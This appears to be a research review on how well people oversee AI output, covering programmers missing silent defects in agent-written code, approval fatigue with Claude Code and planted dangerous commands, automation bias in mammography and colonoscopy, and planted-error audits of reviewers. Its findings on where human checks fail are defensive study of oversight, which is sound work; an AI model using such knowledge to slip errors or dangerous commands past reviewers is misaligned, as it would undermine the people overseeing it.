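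The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it had a silent defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In the last two it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The programmers had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers had told them that passing did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

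People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nine of 12 people fixed the agent's code when it ignored refunds in a billing program, but only one of 12 fixed it when it merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Average confidence on the timetable task was still 4.1.

The rarity of defects can't explain these misses, because four of the six tasks began with defective code. That high rate also makes the experiment a poor model of vigilance work, since people who supervise a good agent see far fewer defects. Research on rare targets suggests they would miss a larger share of them.

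### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, people did more than run the required checks. The researchers traced how far each person got, and the 43 misses break down as follows.

| How far the person got | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that the defect affected | 5 |
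| Produced a result that revealed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The billing task shows why general checks often failed. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and the agent's code left the full charge. To find the error this way, a person had to realize that refunds could go wrong, test one, and notice that the balance was wrong. A person who asks the agent to "check the code" relies on the agent that made the mistake to think of refunds.

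The misses were not all lapses of attention. Someone who doesn't know what to test can concentrate hard and still miss the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, these rates are imprecise, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Telling one participant to be more vigilant would probably not have helped much, because they understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, and so accepted the code and ran the tests.

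The five people who had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise it are more like the inspectors and pilots who looked but did not notice what was there.

### Feeling careful and being careful

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code, running tests and asking questions. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. A programmer who reruns the example three times, feels sure of the result and still misses the defect has high perceived and behavioural oversight but no effective oversight.

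People's confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether their oversight was effective. In the second round of three tasks, it averaged 4.2 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.9 when they missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

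Heart rate, breathing and eye movements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures either. Keyboard activity did, but less typing went with success, the opposite of what a manager might expect. When people fixed a silent defect, they had spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have used these pauses to read the code or think about what could go wrong.

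### What visible failures did

People readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but this is weak evidence that they were paying attention, because the failed check alerted them to the problem and stopped them from moving on. Passing checks give people a reason to stop looking. One participant, for example, assumed that the code was correct once the tests and the required checks had passed.

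People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they completed a task with correct code in between. The researchers suggest that failure renews scrutiny, but that a single success may be enough to weaken it again. They call this evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people.

Another reason for doubt is that people who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed 39%. If a failure makes people careful for a while, their success rate should rise above 39% and then return to it. The 9% rate is far lower, so chance or some peculiarity of those six people probably explains part of the difference. A correct result might also make people more trusting than they were at the start, but this experiment is too small to show that.

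Learning about their own misses may have had a more lasting effect. After the first round, the researchers showed people how their three solutions had done. People then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not make extra checks in more tasks than before, but they recognised more of the defects. One said that the results made him suspect a trap, so he checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two because everyone saw their results.

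### Reviewing code with and without AI

*Looks Fine to Me* does not show whether the agent made the programmers less vigilant, because every task involved an agent. They might have missed just as many defects in a colleague's code.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared code reviews with and without AI in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems, from misleading comments to logic errors. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a ChatGPT review. In a third condition, the developers started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers said an AI had written. There were 24 reviews of each kind.

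Developers reported a median of 50% of the planted problems whether they started from scratch or from ChatGPT's review. But ChatGPT had already found 42% of the problems on average. If developers who started from its review had found half of the remaining 58%, the same rate as from scratch, the total would have been 71%. They seem to have added only about 8 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed.

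This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. The study was also small, so the true figure for reviews with ChatGPT could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Still, it is the clearest sign so far that AI help can make people who work with code worse at finding what the AI missed.

The developers seem to have tried just as hard with AI help as without it. Their reviews took about as long, and they were equally confident. But with AI help they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on, and different reviewers' comments overlapped more. Together, the reviews that started from ChatGPT's review covered 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 for those written from scratch.

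But developers in the third condition, who started with the complete list, kept all four of its problems on average and reported 5.6 more. Those who started from scratch reported 7.7 problems, about two of them planted, so they also found between five and six others. The complete list therefore didn't stop developers from looking for more, at least in a program short enough to read in full.

In this study the AI was the first to review the code, which it hadn't written. To isolate the effect of supervising an agent, researchers would have to give programmers identical code and tell some that an agent wrote it and others that a colleague did. A third group could first watch the agent work, which might either help them understand the code or persuade them that it is sound.

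### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company began replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), was that users approved 97% of requests.

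If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive person will approve 99% of them, so such a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that many people were approving by reflex, as the company infers. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they were still exercising some judgement. They may have saved their attention for the decisions that mattered most to them, which would be sensible. But rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean catching an error, since the user may just have wanted something else.

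The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If a tester who read the request had an 80% chance of recognising the danger, only about one in six read it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is the closest evidence on coding agents to Mackworth's clock. But the testers may have learned to expect harmless requests rather than become less attentive. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who approved requests fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 before the dangerous one appeared.

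The testers were also not working on their own code, and developers might be more careful with files they care about. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison favoured it. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised that only to 89.6%, because the testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through. The article does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, so its false-alarm rate here is unknown.

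### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one prompt.)

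Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This suggests that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without any extra monitoring, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead.

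Experienced users may also have longer turns, so they have more actions to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study, a prompt from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If the same difference holds between long-standing and new users, long-standing users interrupted about 0.75% of actions, compared with about 1% for new users. Only about a third of all interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

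Other figures are more consistent with well-placed trust. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the later study, experts delegated more per prompt, and about twice as many of their sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success. People who check less often may therefore be responding to an agent that needs less checking, which would be reasonable under the cost calculation for the invoice clerk.

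Verified success doesn't show whether experienced users' trust is well placed. A session counts as a verified success if a classifier judges that the person achieved their goal and there is firm evidence for it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's own confirmation. A silent defect can get past all of these. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the required checks passed whether or not people had noticed the defect, and most of those who missed it would have confirmed that the work was done. Testing whether the trust is well placed would require examining the code these users accepted and counting the errors.

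### Fatigue from supervising several agents

Many developers now run several agents at once. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers about the mental fatigue that comes from using or overseeing too much AI. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that about 14% of AI users said they had experienced it, and that those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives a figure of 18% for software engineering.

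Rogelberg (2026) notes in *'AI brain fry' is real* that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. This seems closer to the overload described by resource theories than to the drowsiness of drivers in automated cars. A person supervising one agent may have nothing to do for long stretches, but with five agents there may not be enough time to read what any of them has done.

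The survey didn't measure vigilance, though. Some workers said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way, but nobody counted the AI errors they missed. People with demanding jobs may use more agents and be more tired for reasons unrelated to the agents. Fatigue can also be a sign that someone is still checking carefully, since a developer who approves everything without reading it may not get tired.

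### Signs of waning attention

If people can't tell when their own oversight is failing, an organisation might look for signs in their behaviour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, proposes several signs but tests none of them. Other research is relevant to some of them.

| Proposed sign | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay as common, or take no longer when the work is more complex | In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 where they missed it |
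| People disagree with the agent less often | The idea draws on research into repeated medical alerts, but a better agent would produce the same pattern |
| People stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | A new proposal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people had made extra checks in 37 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect |
| The agent's answers become more confident or easier to skim as the user tires | A new proposal, not yet tested |
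| People miss errors planted in the agent's work | Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, and Anthropic's dangerous commands applied the method to approvals |

Planted errors have the best support because they measure misses directly. The other signs are indirect, and no study in the table has shown that they predict when a particular person is about to miss something. Even the large difference in time is hard to interpret, because the 10.8 minutes include time people spent fixing the defect after finding it. A researcher could validate an indirect sign by testing whether it predicts which planted errors a person will miss, using only the person's behavior before each error appeared.

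The number of extra checks looks like an especially unpromising measure, since most people who missed a defect had made some. Recording whether a check could have revealed the error would be more useful, but this requires knowing what the error is. An organisation that plants errors knows what they are, so it could also see whether a reviewer never tested the right thing or tested it and misread the result. A reviewer who never tested the right thing may need help deciding what to test, while one who misread the result may need a rest or more training.

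The paper also warns that these measures amount to workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit them. A developer who knows a manager tracks review times can leave each request open for a minute while reading email.

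## Trained reviewers working with AI in medicine and research

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students, drivers or paid volunteers. Doctors who read mammograms or search the bowel for growths look for rare abnormalities every working day, and they know how a miss can harm a patient. Researchers who check published results also have training that the students lacked.

An AI could affect these reviewers through the information it gives them, through its mere presence, or through its absence once they have come to rely on it. Few studies separate these effects, so the interpretation of a result depends on which conditions the researchers compared.

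### Where radiologists look

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms with and without a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions and scored each from 1 to 100.

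With the AI, the radiologists found 87.2% of the cancers, compared with 81.7% without it (p = .06), and correctly cleared 91.1% of the healthy cases, compared with 89.0% (p = .46). Neither change was statistically significant. But the chance that a radiologist rated a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one rose from 93% to 97%, which was clearly significant. By the formulas given earlier, d' rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 and the criterion hardly changed, so the radiologists got better at telling cancer cases from healthy ones.

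With AI, the radiologists also spent longer looking at the region with the cancer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but the share of the breast they looked at closely fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. Total reading time stayed at about 30 seconds. Jessie Gommers suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that radiologists felt reassured when the AI score was low and took a second look when it was high.

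The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the AI's information from that of its presence, but the marks and scores are a much more likely cause, because presence alone would hardly draw people's eyes to the right part of an image. The narrower search is a problem when a cancer lies where the AI has marked nothing, but it isn't necessarily a fault. Even without AI, radiologists looked closely at only about a ninth of the breast, and with it they may have skipped only regions they would have dismissed anyway.

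AI marks can widen a reader's search rather than narrow it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 pilot study of chest X-rays, found that readers who saw boxes around suspicious areas took longer and looked at more of the lungs.

### Cancers the AI fails to mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how AI errors affect people reading mammograms. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed.

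On those 14 cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also paused their gaze on fewer points per second with the AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign that readers searched less and so overlooked cancers (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

Less searching probably explains only part of the loss, because the rate of pauses fell by about 6% while detection fell by nearly half. Like the students who checked circuit boards after a robot, the readers may have looked at a cancer without noticing it, or seen it and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

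That decision can be reasonable. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy breasts unmarked. The absence of a mark divides the odds of cancer by nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). In the signal detection model used for rare errors, a reader with a d' of 2 should respond by raising the threshold by ln(9)/2, or 1.1 standard deviations. A reader who would catch 71% of the unmarked cancers alone would catch about 29% of them with the AI, even while paying as much attention. A fall like the one Taib and colleagues found could therefore come from readers trusting the AI as much as they should trust an accurate one. In this test the trust was misplaced, because the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

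The readers also became less likely to flag healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked. They cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% without it. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an accompanying editorial, credits experienced readers with good judgement about false marks.

Other explanations are possible. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly flagged a healthy case when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The AI had marked the case three times, with scores of just 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A low score may reassure a reader even when it comes with a mark. Or the readers may have become more reluctant to flag anything the second time, regardless of the AI, which would also have lowered their detection of the cancers the AI missed. A group that read the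 cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

### How detection can rise while people miss more of what the AI misses

A week after the study by Taib and colleagues appeared, the same journal published a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists. Both findings can be true of the same readers, although AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes them as pointing in opposite directions.

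Here is an invented example with 100 cancers, of which the AI marks 90.

| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that the AI marks | 75 | 83 |
| 10 that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| All 100 | 82 | 87 |

The totals match the detection rates in the study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, and the fall from seven to four is close to what Taib and colleagues found. The readers find more cancers overall because the AI marks far more of them than it misses.

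Taib's readers detected cancers that the AI hadn't marked at a rate 32 percentage points lower. With a drop that large, an AI that misses 10% of cancers has to raise detection of the rest by only about 3.6 points to keep the overall detection rate the same (32 × 10 ÷ 90). An AI that misses 35%, as this one did in the test, has to raise it by about 17 points. A hospital that knows only its overall rate can't tell whether its readers are catching fewer of the cancers the AI misses, so it would have to measure those cases separately.

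### Wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Before each rating, the radiologists saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

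| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The supposed AI gave a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap reflects the content of its advice rather than its presence. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is harm from wrong suggestions, because it doesn't include ratings made without a suggestion. If radiologists would have rated 60% correctly alone, the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an AI in clinical use is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

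In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

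Experience may therefore protect people better against a false mark than against a missing one. An expert who checks a false mark can recognise a harmless artery. Without a mark, nothing directs the reader to the cancer, and Taib's readers missed many unmarked cancers despite their long experience. But Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still did much worse with wrong suggestions, so the protection is far from complete.

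Bad advice may do just as much harm when people think it comes from a person instead of an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

Doctors can also underuse good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, the doctors with an AI would have done better on this task by relying on it more. The trial didn't test why they failed to benefit. One possible reason is that judging a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a mark by looking at the marked spot.

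### The Swedish screening trial

The reader studies used small sets of images with a far higher proportion of cancers than in ordinary screening. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in ordinary screening and randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two arrangements. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them.

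Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and cut the amount of reading by 44%. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers found by the next round, compared with 73.8% for standard screening (p = .031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

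Lund University reports that AI-supported screening led to 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = .41). The trial showed only that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

The two results are consistent because the share of cancers caught can rise either when screening finds more cancers or when fewer interval cancers appear. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have appeared before the next round, though they could still have been worth finding early. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

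MASAI compares two ways of running a whole screening programme, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's information or the effect of working beside an AI. For many women, the AI also replaced a second radiologist. If radiologists paid less attention to regions the AI hadn't marked, the totals already reflect any cancers they missed as a result, and the programme with AI still found more. The trial is therefore strong evidence for this use of AI, but almost no evidence about whether individual radiologists became more or less vigilant.

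### A sham AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss 20 to 26% of them in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026). That review describes an AI that acts as a "second observer", watching the same video and signaling possible growths. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

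*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In some of the trials, patients had a second examination straight after the first, which showed what the first had missed. In these trials, doctors missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it.

AI does not always improve detection, and it has less to add where doctors already miss few lesions. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a trial of ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience. Their detection rates were 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, not a significant difference. A trial of 1,373 patients in *Late-breaking trials in IBD* also found almost no difference (54.7% and 53.9%), in clinics where doctors already found adenomas in more than half of patients.

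In an ordinary trial, the doctor can see whether the AI is running. Doctors who know that the AI might reveal what they missed may search harder, as Klinger's students did when a partner could hear their buzzers. The AI would then seem to help even if its alerts were useless.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by using a sham system in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*. They randomly assigned patients to an examination with the real AI or the sham, and the doctor didn't know which was running. An observer, the only person who could see the system's screen, told the doctor about its alerts. Doctors found adenomas in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real AI and in 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham (p = .030).

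Any effect of feeling accompanied should have been the same in both groups, so the difference between them should reflect only the real alerts. The growths that doctors had missed and the AI detected were typically small, flat, the same colour as their surroundings, or at the edge of the picture. Many may therefore have been missed because they were hard to see, and a more alert doctor might have missed them too.

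The sham controls for company but does not measure it, because no group worked without any system. A trial would need three groups:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Sham system against no system | Feeling accompanied, plus any distraction from useless alerts |
| Real AI against sham system | The information in the real alerts |
| Real AI against no system | Everything together |

Comparing the sham trial with an earlier trial by Wang and colleagues that had no sham does not fill the gap, because the difference between their gains could easily be due to chance and the patients were not the same. In the earlier trial, the AI raised detection from 20.3% to 29.1%, a gain of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the sham trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a company effect of four points, a trial would need about 2,000 patients in each group, roughly four times as many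 as Wang and colleagues had.

In both groups, an observer could notice what the doctor had missed, which is closer evaluation than most clinics provide. If this made all the doctors more careful, it left fewer adenomas for the alerts to reveal, and the AI might help more in an ordinary clinic.

### After the AI is switched off

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. According to Sánchez, they compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI into routine practice. All 19 doctors were experienced.

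Before the change, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The AI was off in all these examinations, so the comparison concerns any lasting effect of earlier AI use, not the effect of the AI's alerts or presence during the examination.

The study can't show that the AI caused the fall, because the examinations weren't randomly assigned. The season changed, and the patients may have changed too. Once a clinic has an AI, staff may use it more for some kinds of patients, and those examined without it may be less likely to have adenomas. The association remained after adjusting for measured differences, but adjustment can't remove unrecorded ones.

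The confidence interval may also be too narrow. It matches the interval obtained by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, but 19 doctors carried them out. If a few doctors changed a great deal and the rest hardly at all, the result is less certain than the interval suggests.

If the effect is real, doctors may have got used to searching less widely or waiting for an alert, rather than lost skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Following the doctors for longer without AI would help separate these explanations, since a habit might fade after a few weeks, while a lost skill would probably take longer to recover. To rule out the season as an explanation, researchers could also introduce AI to randomly chosen doctors first and compare all the doctors' examinations without AI in the same months.

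The possible loss matters most to a clinic that uses AI only some of the time. Suppose AI raises detection by 8 points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. The clinic then has a net gain in detection only if it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations (6 ÷ 14). This calculation combines results from different countries and relies on an uncertain finding. A clinic could check its own results by recording detection with and without AI separately.

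The finding has received a lot of attention but little confirmation. Sánchez, who last searched the medical literature in August 2026, found no other study that directly measured how well doctors performed without AI after they had used it.

### Checking published research

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on work closer to supervising a coding agent. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

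Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
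| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims, than human-only teams. The difference was 1.02 errors (confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74) after adjustment for differences between teams and events, and about half a standard deviation before adjustment. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly on the other main outcomes.

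With seven main outcomes, one might differ by chance. The p-value for major errors was .006, which narrowly survives a strict correction for seven tests (7 × .006 = .042). Another measure in the same paper gives a more serious reason for doubt. AI-assisted teams missed only 4 percentage points more of the known errors than human-only teams did, with a confidence interval from 5 points lower to 14 points higher. The average number of errors found can depend heavily on a few teams that found many, and human-only teams varied a great deal. Those that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group.

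Human-only teams were not a high standard either. Across all three groups, the average team missed about 85% of the known errors.

The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams measures the combined effect of everything that came with access to ChatGPT. Its answers may have drawn researchers' attention to the wrong parts of the code, writing prompts may have taken up time, or researchers may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that researchers who take pride in their coding may have tried harder when they had no AI. Participants got no extra reward for finding errors, since all of them could become co-authors regardless of how well their team did.

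The teams that used ChatGPT most tended to find more errors than the teams that used it least, the opposite of what one might expect if using it made people less careful. The difference was not significant, though, and more diligent teams may have both used ChatGPT more and searched harder for errors. In later discussion groups, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no such gain.

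The results of the AI-led teams provide little evidence about vigilance, because team members were not allowed to look at the material that contained the errors. They mainly show what ChatGPT, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could do with limited help between February and November 2024. AI agents have since become far better at running and correcting code, and could probably reproduce many more of the papers and find more of the errors on their own.

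The effect of a better AI on the researchers working with it is harder to predict. Repeating the experiment with current agents could show this effect only if the study separately counted the errors the AI found and those it missed.

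## Designing the human reviewer's role

An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch more of an AI's errors can change how they work, which items reach them, or what they see first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists measures of all three kinds but reports no trials of them. Most of the evidence comes from older experiments with students and pilots, and is much stronger for some measures than others.

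### Making reviewers answer for their errors

Psychologists who study automated aids distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as when a clerk approves a wrong entry because the AI left it unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a clerk changes a correct tax code because the AI marked it as wrong.

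In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka tested how people respond when an automated aid misses events or gives wrong instructions. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right.

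On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. But they handled about 11 more of the other 88 events correctly, so overall they handled about five more events correctly than students without it. The aid would have done more harm than good only if a mistake on one of the 12 events where the aid failed mattered at least 1.8 times as much as a mistake on one of the other 88.

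Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the events made more errors of both kinds. Holding people accountable is meant to give that responsibility back to them. In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were held accountable.

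Accountability worked less well on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that comparison came after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little.

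Reminding reviewers of their responsibility is probably not enough by itself. In an experiment with a decision-support dashboard, people who learned about the system's errors checked it more intensively, but people who learned about their own responsibility did not.

Offices also have to choose what to hold people accountable for. A clerk who is blamed only for wrong payments can avoid blame by querying every entry. If the only complaints come from suppliers annoyed by queries, the clerk will soon stop querying anything. The office could score each clerk on the total cost of wrong payments and needless queries, counting, for example, $50 for each wrong payment and $5 for each needless query. But it would have to know which errors the clerk missed, and usually nobody knows until someone complains.

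### Planted errors

Airports get around this problem with threat image projection, software that inserts prerecorded images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who misses one sees a message afterwards. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use the software to measure how well screeners detect threats.

Planted errors let an organisation score each reviewer, and they give reviewers the feedback that most lack. Evidence from other tasks suggests that this feedback helps. It helped Klinger's students, who heard a buzzer after each miss, and probably the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. Real weapons turn up so rarely that it is much harder to establish how many more of them screeners find because of the projected ones.

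Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should make reviewers readier to flag them, but the extra queries can cost more than the extra catches save. Suppose a clerk with a d' of 2 reviews 2,000 entries, 20 of them wrong, and treats a miss as ten times as bad as a needless query. By the threshold calculation for rare errors, the clerk catches about 9 of the 20 and queries 32 sound entries. Adding 84 planted errors raises the share of faulty entries to about 5%. A clerk who adjusted fully to that share would catch 15 of the 20 real errors but query about 185 sound entries. At the costs above, the extra catches would save about $300 and the extra queries would cost about $765.

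Real people adjust less than this model predicts. Still, an office should plant many errors only if its reviewers flag too few items, given the harm from missed errors and false alarms. If it only wants to measure the reviewers' performance, a few planted errors a week are enough.

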